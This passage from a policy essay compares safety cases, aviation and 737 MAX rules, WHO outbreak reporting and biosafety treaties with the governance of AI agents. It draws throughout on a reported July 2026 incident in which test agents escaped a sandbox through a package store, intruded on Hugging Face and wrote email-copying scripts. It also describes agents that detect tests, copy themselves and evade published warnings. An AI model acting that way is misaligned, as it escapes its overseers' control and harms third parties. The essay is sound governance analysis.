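A safety case is one way to supply it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly refers to a system that is acceptably safe "to deploy". The July agents did their damage during a test, before deployment, and the proposals since then have moved the safety case to an earlier stage.

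The top claim of a safety case for the July test might have been that no agent could reach an outside system. That claim would have depended on two smaller ones, that the sandboxes had no internet connection and that agents could use the internal package store only to fetch software. A reviewer who asked for evidence of the second might have learned that an agent had already reached the internet through the store in May. The safety case would still have omitted any gap that nobody had thought of.

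On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases a goal to work towards. It admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new levels of ability bring behaviour that is difficult to foresee. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists what the documentation should cover:

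- training that does not reward cheating, and checks on whether a model recognises that it is under test;
- sandboxes that the developer attacks with its own models to find gaps;
- live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and records that nobody can alter afterwards.

The guidelines cover training by reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to the public.

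OpenAI's own senior managers would review each safety case, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The veto is a real check, and OpenAI has shown some willingness to wait. In August it kept its largest planned run on hold to gather more evidence of alignment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported. But a research head who wants the new model has much the same conflict of interest as the Japanese ministry that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety would require the reviewer to work for a separate organization.

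OpenAI has asked the US Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. When it made the request, in September 2026, there was no such federal law, though California had just adopted a framework for independent evaluation. The company also wants international standards for what counts as good evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that OpenAI's plan for safety cases is enough, but thinks a developer who carried it out fully would be far ahead of current practice.

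Other industries have learned that a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case that missed the key dangers. The official inquiry found that the people who worked on the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years.

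## Aviation rules for pilotless aircraft and automation failures

Civil aviation is a harder test than nuclear power for premise 1, that existing regimes govern only passive instruments. An autopilot flies most of a typical airline journey, and some aircraft have no pilot on board. Aviation law deals with this by making one person responsible for each flight. After an accident, safety investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts.

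### One pilot for every aircraft

Pilotless aircraft existed by the First World War, some controlled remotely and others uncontrolled. According to ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015), a 1929 amendment to an early aviation treaty barred them from flying over another state without special authorisation. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, keeps that rule. It also requires each state to ensure that pilotless flights in areas open to civil aircraft are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft".

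ICAO takes "without a pilot" to mean without a pilot on board. Article 8 therefore covers both aircraft flown from the ground and fully autonomous aircraft, and a state can refuse entry to either.

The convention's nineteen annexes contain the detailed rules. Their standards bind every member state that has not notified ICAO of a difference, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains. Under Annex 2, the pilot-in-command, whether in the cockpit or at a remote station, has final authority over the aircraft and must ensure it follows the rules of the air. The convention also allows a state to order an aircraft to land if it enters the state's airspace without permission, so a remote pilot must be able to comply.

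ICAO's Council adopted operating standards for remotely piloted aircraft, Annex 6 Part IV, on 18 March 2024, and they apply from 26 November 2026. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025), which turns them into national rules, makes a remote pilot-in-command responsible from the moment the aircraft is ready to move until it has stopped and its engine is off. If a pilot in Fiji hands the aircraft over to a colleague in Australia, the first pilot stays responsible until the second confirms that they have control. Only one station may control the aircraft at a time, and the first station must be able to take back control if the handover fails.

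The radio link between pilot and aircraft can also fail. If the pilot can no longer manage the flight quickly enough, the aircraft must fly itself along a predictable, pre-programmed route set by its operator. Where the airspace requires a transponder, the aircraft sends code 7400 to signal the lost link, and the pilot informs air traffic control as soon as practicable.

Fully autonomous aircraft remain outside these standards. Part IV covers aircraft that a person pilots from a remote station. ICAO's manual excludes autonomous aircraft, defining one as an aircraft that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". A 2017 draft paper for ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft pointed out that this wording had also accidentally excluded lost-link flight, and proposed separate definitions of "automated" and "autonomous".

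ICAO has therefore postponed dealing with autonomous aircraft, the case most relevant to loss of control. Such an aircraft needs a state's special permission under Article 8, but these standards do not specify what would make the aircraft safe enough to receive it.

Two of ICAO's ideas would still suit AI agents. The first is that ICAO expects each remote station to control one aircraft at a time. OpenAI, by contrast, launched tens of thousands of agents in July without its usual monitoring. The second is a fixed procedure for an aircraft that loses its link. A developer could similarly require an agent that loses contact with its supervisor to stop in a fixed way, but an agent that plans its own steps may find a way around that instruction, which the aircraft cannot do.

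### Separate rules for crimes and accidents

Annex 17 deals with "unlawful interference", such as hijacking, sabotage and false bomb threats. Its measures, such as passenger screening and staff background checks, are designed for cases where someone intends harm.

Annex 13 covers the investigation of accidents and serious incidents, even when nobody did anything wrong. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the annex's rule that the sole objective of an investigation is prevention, not "to apportion blame or liability". Investigators need to hear about mistakes, and a mechanic who fears prosecution has a reason to hide them. The annex therefore restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than the investigation. Courts and prosecutors can still hold their own inquiries.

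The division is hardest to maintain when investigators suspect a crime. ICAO reported in March 2026 that some states had ended safety investigations or transferred them entirely to other organisations, so that final reports came late or never. Its Council responded by amending Annex 13, with effect from 23 November 2028. Under the amendment, investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay, and a state with a conflict of interest may delegate the investigation or invite observers. In 2014, Ukraine delegated to the Netherlands the investigation of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine.

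An AI agency would need both kinds of rule, and it would have to act before knowing which one applied. When Hugging Face detected the intrusion in July, nobody there could be sure whether it was a crime or another company's failed test. An inquiry modeled on Annex 13 could have begun that day. Under that annex, as under the convention on nuclear accident notification, an event triggers the duty to act, whatever its cause.

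But the threshold would need to change. Annex 13 counts an event as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft is seriously damaged or goes missing. A stolen password meets none of these conditions. "Serious incident" is a better starting point, because it differs from an accident only in the result. The agent at OpenAI that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email but never ran them might qualify.

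### From a crash to a changed design

The country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation and notifies the other countries involved. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and the airline's home country, can each appoint an accredited representative, who takes part in the investigation and may bring advisers from the manufacturer. ICAO's *Fact Sheet Accident Investigation* adds that a country whose citizens died can send an expert to visit the site and follow progress. ICAO officials join only if the country in charge asks them to.

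According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the lead state should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and may keep it confidential. It later sends a draft of the final report to the other participating states for comment. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a flowchart from the airlines' trade association, lists 12 months as the deadline for the public final report. If the investigation takes longer, the state must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash.

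Accident investigators can recommend safety changes to an aircraft but cannot order them. They often send their recommendations to the regulator in the country where the aircraft was designed, which has 90 days to explain what it is doing or why it will do nothing. A regulator that accepts a recommendation can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order to replace a part, update software or change a procedure by a set date. Other countries then usually apply the directive to their own aircraft, and an airline that ignores it is not allowed to fly the aircraft.

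### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is probably the closest aviation has come to software acting against its operators. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design and mounted them further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

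MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. One activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about half its nose-down range, in roughly ten seconds. The pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but if the reading was still high, MCAS activated again five seconds after they released the switch.

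After Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor caused MCAS, an automated flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, to push the nose down repeatedly. A repair shop had probably miscalibrated the replacement sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault, cut off power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely, but their report did not mention this step.

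The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to stop a runaway stabiliser and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over some 45 years, or one every three years, but the second crash came less than five months after the first.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. The pilots cut off power to the stabiliser motor as Boeing had advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

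China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day, while the FAA told other regulators that the design was airworthy. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union's regulator acted on 12 March. Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft on 13 March after studying satellite data that suggested a flight path similar to Lion Air's. The United States grounded the aircraft later that day.

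States usually rely on the regulator in the country of design because it knows the aircraft best. In this case, other states protected their passengers by ignoring that regulator's judgement, and they acted before anyone had established the cause. No state needed ICAO's permission to close its airspace. An AI treaty should preserve a similar right to block a system, although blocking would be harder to enforce because an AI system, unlike an airliner, could copy itself.

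### How certification failed

Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time. It raised the limit during flight testing, and some FAA staff who assessed the aircraft did not know about the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An international panel of regulators found in October 2019 that the documents submitted to the FAA did not treat MCAS as a complete system, which made its dangers harder to see.

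The safety analysis of MCAS assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false activation within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Most airline pilots had never heard of MCAS because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of their manual.

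These failures matter for the safety cases that OpenAI proposes, because OpenAI's own managers would review those cases. Boeing had an outside regulator and still persuaded it to accept a weak analysis. An outside reviewer helps only if the developer must report each change to the system and the reviewer has the staff to check it.

The repair was fairly simple: the new software compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each steep-angle event, and it cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can correct by pulling on the control column. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding, and required simulator training for pilots.

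### Why MCAS was still an instrument

MCAS was fixed code that turned the same inputs into the same output, though it must have looked like an opponent to the pilots because it pushed the nose down again each time they corrected it. It had no goal of lowering the nose and no model of what the pilots wanted. When the Ethiopian crew cut off power to the stabiliser motor, MCAS did not try to restore it, and it worked again only because the crew switched the power back on.

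The dangerous behaviour of MCAS came from a few design choices that engineers could find in the program and fix. Every MAX ran the same software, so one correction was enough for the whole fleet. Three of the five questions asked about every precedent have the simplest answers here, because MCAS did not spread, adapt or anticipate countermeasures.

The case is therefore consistent with most of premise 1, but it counts against the idea that regulators can handle a harmful machine only by finding a guilty human. US prosecutors pursued Boeing, which agreed in 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge. They charged only one employee, whom a jury acquitted. The aircraft was already flying again by then, because repairing it required knowing how MCAS had failed but did not require a conviction.

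### Incident investigation for AI

Several people have proposed a similar system for AI. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, follows aviation's practice of sharing accident records. METR's list of questions for AI investigations has the same aim.

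The United States has tried something close to this for cyberattacks. Its Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 and produced a detailed report on a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service. But it could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and some members worked for technology firms. In January 2025 the government dismissed the members while the board was investigating the hacking of American telephone companies. An AI board would need legal powers and some protection from the sitting government.

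OpenAI restricted what investigators could examine in the inquiry into the July attack. Under the 2026 amendment to Annex 13, an aircraft manufacturer could not set such limits.

A more fundamental objection is that a retrained AI model is no longer the system that failed. Boeing's engineers could change a few rules in MCAS and leave the rest alone, but retraining changes many weights at once, and nobody can tell from the weights whether the dangerous tendency is gone or what else has changed. OpenAI suspected that the email scripts were themselves a side effect of training a model to resist prompt injection. The developer may also have replaced the model several times by the time investigators finish a 12-month report.

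The objection is strong against a finding about a model's behavior, such as "this model seeks out the scorer", but weaker against findings about the test environment. OpenAI had connected a supposedly isolated package store to the internet and failed to pass on warnings from an earlier incident. Those faults would endanger a test of any capable model, and OpenAI could fix them without knowing why the agents behaved as they did.

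A regulator could also require developers to preserve the original weights, instructions and logs after an incident, as investigators preserve wreckage. Investigators could then run the failed model thousands of times, changing one condition at a time, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft. They could repeat the tests on its successor to see whether the behaviour persists. However, the model might detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, a problem that did not arise with MCAS in the simulator.

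## International health rules for outbreaks

Unlike the software behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which could not leave the aircraft, a virus can travel around the world without anyone using it as a tool. This makes it a counterexample to premise 1, the claim that existing control regimes govern only passive instruments. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, administers the control regime for outbreaks, the International Health Regulations.

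The 1969 version of these rules required states to report only a few named diseases, and by the 1980s only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained on the list. In November 2002, people in Guangdong, in southern China, began to fall ill with an unfamiliar pneumonia, later named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). SARS was not on the list, so China had no duty to report it, and it sent WHO no official report until February 2003. The disease reached more than two dozen countries and killed 774 people. WHO's members had been revising the rules since 1995 without much urgency, and SARS pushed them to finish. The new Regulations have 196 states parties, and Patel and George describe them in *Updating the International Health Regulations* as a response to SARS. They entered into force on 15 June 2007, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)*, from Bahrain's Ministry of Health.

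The 2005 Regulations require states to report events, not just listed diseases. They define disease as an illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that could significantly harm people. A natural outbreak, a laboratory leak and an attack with anthrax therefore all trigger the same duty to report. As with the convention on nuclear accidents, a state doesn't need to identify who was responsible first.

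### From a hospital ward to Geneva

Suppose doctors in a port city see 20 patients with severe pneumonia in one week. Tests for influenza and the other usual causes come back negative. Three patients die, and two nurses who treated them fall ill.

The hospital alerts the health authorities, and the news reaches the national focal point, an office that every state must keep open to WHO around the clock. The state has 48 hours to assess the event, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. Its officials use a decision tool in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which asks four questions:

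1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

The state must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to any two of the four questions. In the port city, the deaths and the sick nurses make the event serious, and the negative tests make it unusual. Those two answers require notification, even though nobody has identified the germ or knows where it came from. The third question is harder because the sick nurses suggest that the disease spreads between people, but no case has appeared abroad. The fourth would require officials to guess how other governments will react.

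WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* lists four diseases that states must report in all circumstances, without working through the questions: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and human influenza caused by a new subtype. Under the UK government's protocol, the country's focal point must report such a case within 24 hours of confirmation, and may talk to WHO earlier if doctors strongly suspect one.

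For other events, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* lists what the notification should include where possible, such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and the measures taken. A state that uses all the time allowed would notify WHO three days after the news reached the capital. But the 24 hours start only after the assessment, so a slow assessment delays notification without breaching the 24-hour limit.

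### Reports that governments did not send

Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets WHO use outbreak reports from sources other than the government of the state concerned, such as newspapers, doctors' mailing lists or another state. Before acting on such a report, WHO must try to verify it with the state concerned. Under Article 10, that state has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the state refuses WHO's offer to work together, WHO can share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough.

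In an average month, WHO staff scanned 60,000 pieces of information and found about 1,000 relevant signals, which led to 35 new events (WHO, 2023). From 2007 to 2022, states reported 4,861 events, and WHO declared seven international emergencies, or about one for every 700 events. Few reports therefore lead to an emergency declaration, which probably makes it easier for a government to report an event.

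WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", normally after consulting a committee of outside experts. The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, defined in the International Health Regulations as "non-binding advice". They lapse after three months unless WHO renews them.

On 17 May 2026, the Director-General declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. He did so before the committee met, as dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency* reported. The Regulations allow this when the affected state agrees that there is an emergency.

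### What the alerts achieved

Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when three countries had over 1,700 confirmed and suspected cases between them. More than 11,000 people died in the epidemic. In 2015 the Associated Press reported, citing internal emails, that WHO officials had hesitated partly because a declaration could anger the affected countries and hurt their economies.

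With COVID-19, the unofficial route worked quickly at first. On 31 December 2019, WHO picked up a public notice from the city of Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia, and the next day it asked China to verify the report. China sent details on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided, and the Director-General did not declare an emergency until 30 January. Meanwhile, confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818 in a week, partly because of more testing.

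In May 2021 an independent panel, which WHO had set up at its members' request, concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for declaring an emergency by 22 January 2020. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments still waited to see what would happen after the declaration. An earlier alarm might therefore have saved only a few days. When governments did act, their responses differed. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) contrasts Sweden's reliance on voluntary measures with China's strict quarantines. It cites an official toll of more than 7 million deaths and estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths.

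In 2026, WHO declared the Ebola emergency much earlier in the outbreak than it had in 2014. At that point Congo had eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases. Uganda then brought its outbreak under control and had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). But by 17 November, the epidemic had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, the Director-General told the committee (WHO, 2026). An early alert helps only if responders have the means to act on it. There was no approved vaccine for this species of Ebola virus, and fighting in eastern Congo made containment harder.

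### The penalty for early reporting

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told WHO about a worrying new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron. Within two days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry called the restrictions "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

The Regulations are supposed to prevent this. According to WHO's *International health regulations*, they include provisions to limit the economic harm to governments that report outbreaks, and other states need a clear public health justification for an embargo. A state whose measures significantly interfere with travel or trade must give WHO its reasons, and WHO can ask it to reconsider, but the Regulations set no penalty. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda*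 (2026) reported that in May 2026 WHO advised against border closures, arguing that they could push travellers to informal crossings that are harder to monitor. A day after WHO declared the Ebola emergency, HealthDay's *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings* (2026) reported entry restrictions by the United States, which had left WHO earlier that year.

The deterrence formula for nuclear inspections also fits a government that is deciding whether to report. If it hides an outbreak successfully, it saves T, the cost of the bans that would follow a report. If others find out, it suffers the bans anyway and an extra loss R. With p as the probability of discovery, reporting is cheaper if

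p > T/(T + R)

If the bans cost a state four times as much as the loss from being caught, reporting is the better choice only when the probability of discovery exceeds 80%. If other states halve the bans, the threshold falls to 67%. Unofficial reports raise the probability of discovery, so Article 9 gives states less reason to stay silent as well as speeding up detection. The model leaves out foreign aid and the growth of the outbreak itself, both of which give states more reason to report.

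Closing a border is sometimes reasonable, though. New Zealand largely closed its border in 2020 and, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, had early success in controlling the virus. A travel ban may protect the country that imposes it while making the next government with an outbreak slower to report it.

An AI agency would face the same conflict. States should be able to block a dangerous AI system, as they grounded the 737 MAX. But if they respond to a report by blocking every service from the reporting country or company, the next developer will hesitate to report. Blocking only the dangerous system would discourage reporting less. Another option is legal protection. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps developers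 in court but doesn't stop customers from leaving. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, lists the difficulty of rewarding disclosure among the problems with AI incident management.

### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, WHO's members amended the Regulations, adopting the changes on 1 June 2024. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, says the United States started the process. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* lists a new warning level called a "pandemic emergency", commitments to solidarity and equity, and a mechanism to coordinate funding for national health systems. Patel and George had argued that the yes-or-no emergency declaration needed revision. The amendments added a higher level but did not add an earlier warning.

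The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for every state that had not rejected them. The United States and a few other countries rejected them. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, says they did so mainly to assert national sovereignty over health security, which it considers misguided.

This opt-out procedure took less than 16 months, whereas ratifying the amendment on protecting nuclear material took years. An AI agency that had to update its list of reportable events every year could hardly work without such a procedure. But the procedure does not bind a state that objects, and an objection from the United States would matter a great deal because most of the world's AI computing power is there.

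The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, is a separate treaty and needs ratification. States cannot yet sign it because they have not finished its annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for fairer access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. This exchange is meant to settle an old dispute, in which Indonesia withheld bird flu samples from WHO in 2007 because it feared that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

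Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains that developed countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously, which would make claims to the benefits unenforceable. In September 2026 the negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories should take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed on 13 November that they now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly.

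AI developers could raise a similar objection to sharing evidence after an incident. A copy of the escaped model would be the most useful evidence for investigators, but the model is also the developer's most valuable product.

### An AI agent and the four questions

Officials could ask the same four questions about an AI agent. Suppose a developer in country A has trained an agent that has copied itself to rented servers in countries B and C. The developer cannot shut the copies down, but they have done no damage so far.

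The impact is probably not serious yet. The event is unusual and has already crossed two borders, so the answers to the second and third questions are yes. The answer to the fourth is uncertain, since other states might block traffic from the companies that host the servers. Two yes answers are enough, so B would have to notify the agency before any harm had occurred and without knowing whether a criminal had set the agent loose. If agents copied themselves every week, however, the event would no longer be unusual, and a rule modelled on Annex 2 would depend more on how officials judged the damage.

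The July 2026 incident is a rough test of the deadlines. Hugging Face shut out the last agents on 13 July. Three days of assessment and notification would have ended on 16 July, the day the company publicly disclosed the incident, so a duty to notify would have gained little time.

A request for verification might have achieved more. If Hugging Face had alerted an agency on 13 July and the agency had given every frontier developer 24 hours to say whether the agents were its own, OpenAI would have had a reason to search its systems almost a week before it made the connection. A poor search could still have led it to answer "no" incorrectly.

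### Published proposals for AI

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adapts for AI the Regulations' list of diseases that states must always report. On the adapted list, three kinds of event call for an international response before anyone has confirmed harm: help from an AI system with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights from its developer's control, and loss of developer control. The researchers considered intent as a criterion but left it out, because investigators can rarely determine it early on and the Regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

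The laws now in force mostly apply only after harm has occurred. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts the removal of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A health rule written this way would not cover a missing vial of smallpox virus until someone caught the disease.

Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten real or alleged incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. The only case classed as loss of control involved a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and it qualified only for an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model, so it is hard to say whether any developer had lost control. The sample is small, and other assessors might have classified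 some cases differently.

Other proposals set deadlines for reporting incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that the EU's code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that agency would coordinate any containment. Even 24 hours may be too long if agents act as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face.

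A government can learn about an outbreak from its hospitals, but developers hold most of the early evidence of AI incidents. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers also have the least institutional incentive to report, and conclude that reporting should be mandatory. Third parties can provide some of the missing information, as Hugging Face did, but only after a system has reached them.

### Identification and foresight

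Health officials also have laboratories that can identify the pathogen. A Chinese team published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and two days later WHO published a protocol for a test. Laboratories on every continent could then identify the same virus. The test detects short stretches of the genome, so it usually still works after other parts of the genome mutate.

An AI model has no equally robust marker. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the model's weights file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Investigators could instead look for characteristic answers, though a model that detected the test might answer differently. An agent can also run on one company's servers while it attacks another's, as in July, so the victim may never have a copy of the model to examine.

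The larger difference is that an AI agent could anticipate controls and look for unmonitored ways around them, which a virus cannot do. Omicron partly escaped the immunity that people had acquired from vaccines and earlier infections, but this happened through selection, after the immunity existed. Travellers may avoid an airport because they expect screening there, which is why WHO worried about informal crossings.

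A runaway agent could also read a public warning that describes how to recognise it, and learn what to change. WHO already has a restricted website for national focal points and publishes outbreak news for everyone else. An AI agency would need a restricted channel even more, and would have to assume that an agent might get into it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* suggests emergency telephone lines staffed around the clock, which would at least keep the first warning off the network that the agent is using.

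## Biosafety rules for living organisms that spread on their own

Premise 1 is that existing regimes govern only passive instruments. Genetically modified organisms are a better counterexample than a natural virus, which nobody made. Laboratories and companies make these organisms for a purpose, and the organisms then reproduce without further help. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety governs how they move between countries. Governments adopted it in January 2000 as an addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 treaty on protecting nature. It entered into force in September 2003 and has more than 170 parties.

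The *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) covers "living modified organisms", which carry a new combination of genes obtained through modern biotechnology. "Living" means able to transfer or replicate genetic material, so the term includes viruses. Modified maize grain falls under the Protocol because it can sprout, but maize flour is not a living organism.

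### Consent before the first shipment

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to sell Kenyan farmers maize seed with an added gene that protects against caterpillars. Before the first shipment, Brazil must notify Kenya in writing or make the company do so. The notice must describe the plant, the modification, the habitats where the plant could persist and any existing risk assessment. It must also state whether Brazil bans or restricts the seed.

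Kenya has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to decide. It can approve the import, attach conditions, refuse, extend the deadline or ask for more information, which pauses the 270-day count. The Protocol calls this procedure advance informed agreement. Silence at either deadline does not count as approval, unless Kenya has told the company that it may go ahead without written consent. This rule protects a country with few specialists, because a company cannot win approval by sending more paperwork than the ministry can read.

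The decision must rest on a risk assessment under Annex III of the Protocol. Assessors identify new traits that could do harm, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be where the organism will live, and judge whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. They compare the organism with its unmodified parent. For the maize, they might ask whether it kills harmless insects, and whether it kills more of them than ordinary maize sprayed with insecticide does. Kenya can require the company to carry out the assessment and pay for it. That saves public money, but it gives the work to a company that wants approval, as the American aviation regulator did with Boeing.

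Under Article 10(6), the precautionary clause, a lack of scientific certainty about possible harm "shall not prevent" the importing state from taking a decision to avoid or minimise that harm. Kenya may therefore refuse the seed without proving that it is dangerous, though the clause does not require it to. Under Annex III, missing knowledge is not in itself evidence of high risk or of no risk.

Two exceptions considerably narrow the advance agreement procedure. Grain for food, animal feed or processing follows a lighter procedure: a state that approves a crop for domestic use tells the other states within 15 days through an online exchange, the Biosafety Clearing-House. Organisms for "contained use", such as research in a closed laboratory that meets the importing state's standards, need no advance agreement.

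### After an escape

A different rule applies when an organism crosses a border without anyone shipping it. Under Article 17, a state must notify the countries at risk as soon as it knows of a release on its territory, if the organism may reach them and is likely to do significant harm to biodiversity there. The notice should describe the organism, the estimated quantity, the date and circumstances of the release, and possible ways to manage the risk. The state must also consult those countries immediately so that they can take emergency measures. These duties apply even if nobody is at fault, as with the rules on disease outbreaks. The parties later asked governments for real cases and for details of their warning systems, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *BS-VII/10. Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures (Article 17)*.

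An escape in the United States, which has not joined the Protocol, shows what clean-up can involve. In 2003, wind carried pollen and seed out of a field trial in Oregon, where the Scotts company was growing a golf-course grass engineered to survive a common weedkiller. Researchers found that the pollen had fertilised other grass up to 21 km away. Scotts paid a $500,000 penalty in 2007, but the grass was still growing wild a decade later.

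The Protocol left rules on liability to be negotiated later. Under Article 27, the parties were to try to finish them within four years of their first meeting in 2004. They adopted the rules in October 2010 as the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which took effect in March 2018 with far fewer members than the main treaty.

Under the Supplementary Protocol, a state must require the operator to report significant damage to biodiversity, assess it, and take reasonable steps to contain and repair it. Depending on national law, the operator may be the developer, permit holder, exporter, importer or carrier. If the operator does nothing, the state can do the work and recover the cost. The state must establish that the organism caused the damage, but not that the operator was careless. The operator must also act when damage is sufficiently likely but has not yet happened.

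### How a gene drive spreads

The Protocol's drafters were thinking mainly of crops, which farmers sow every year and can stop sowing. The Protocol is much harder to apply to gene drives.

A parent normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half its offspring, so a modification in a few released insects tends to stay rare. In the most common design, a gene drive makes an enzyme that cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. A parent that inherited one copy then passes the drive to nearly all its offspring.

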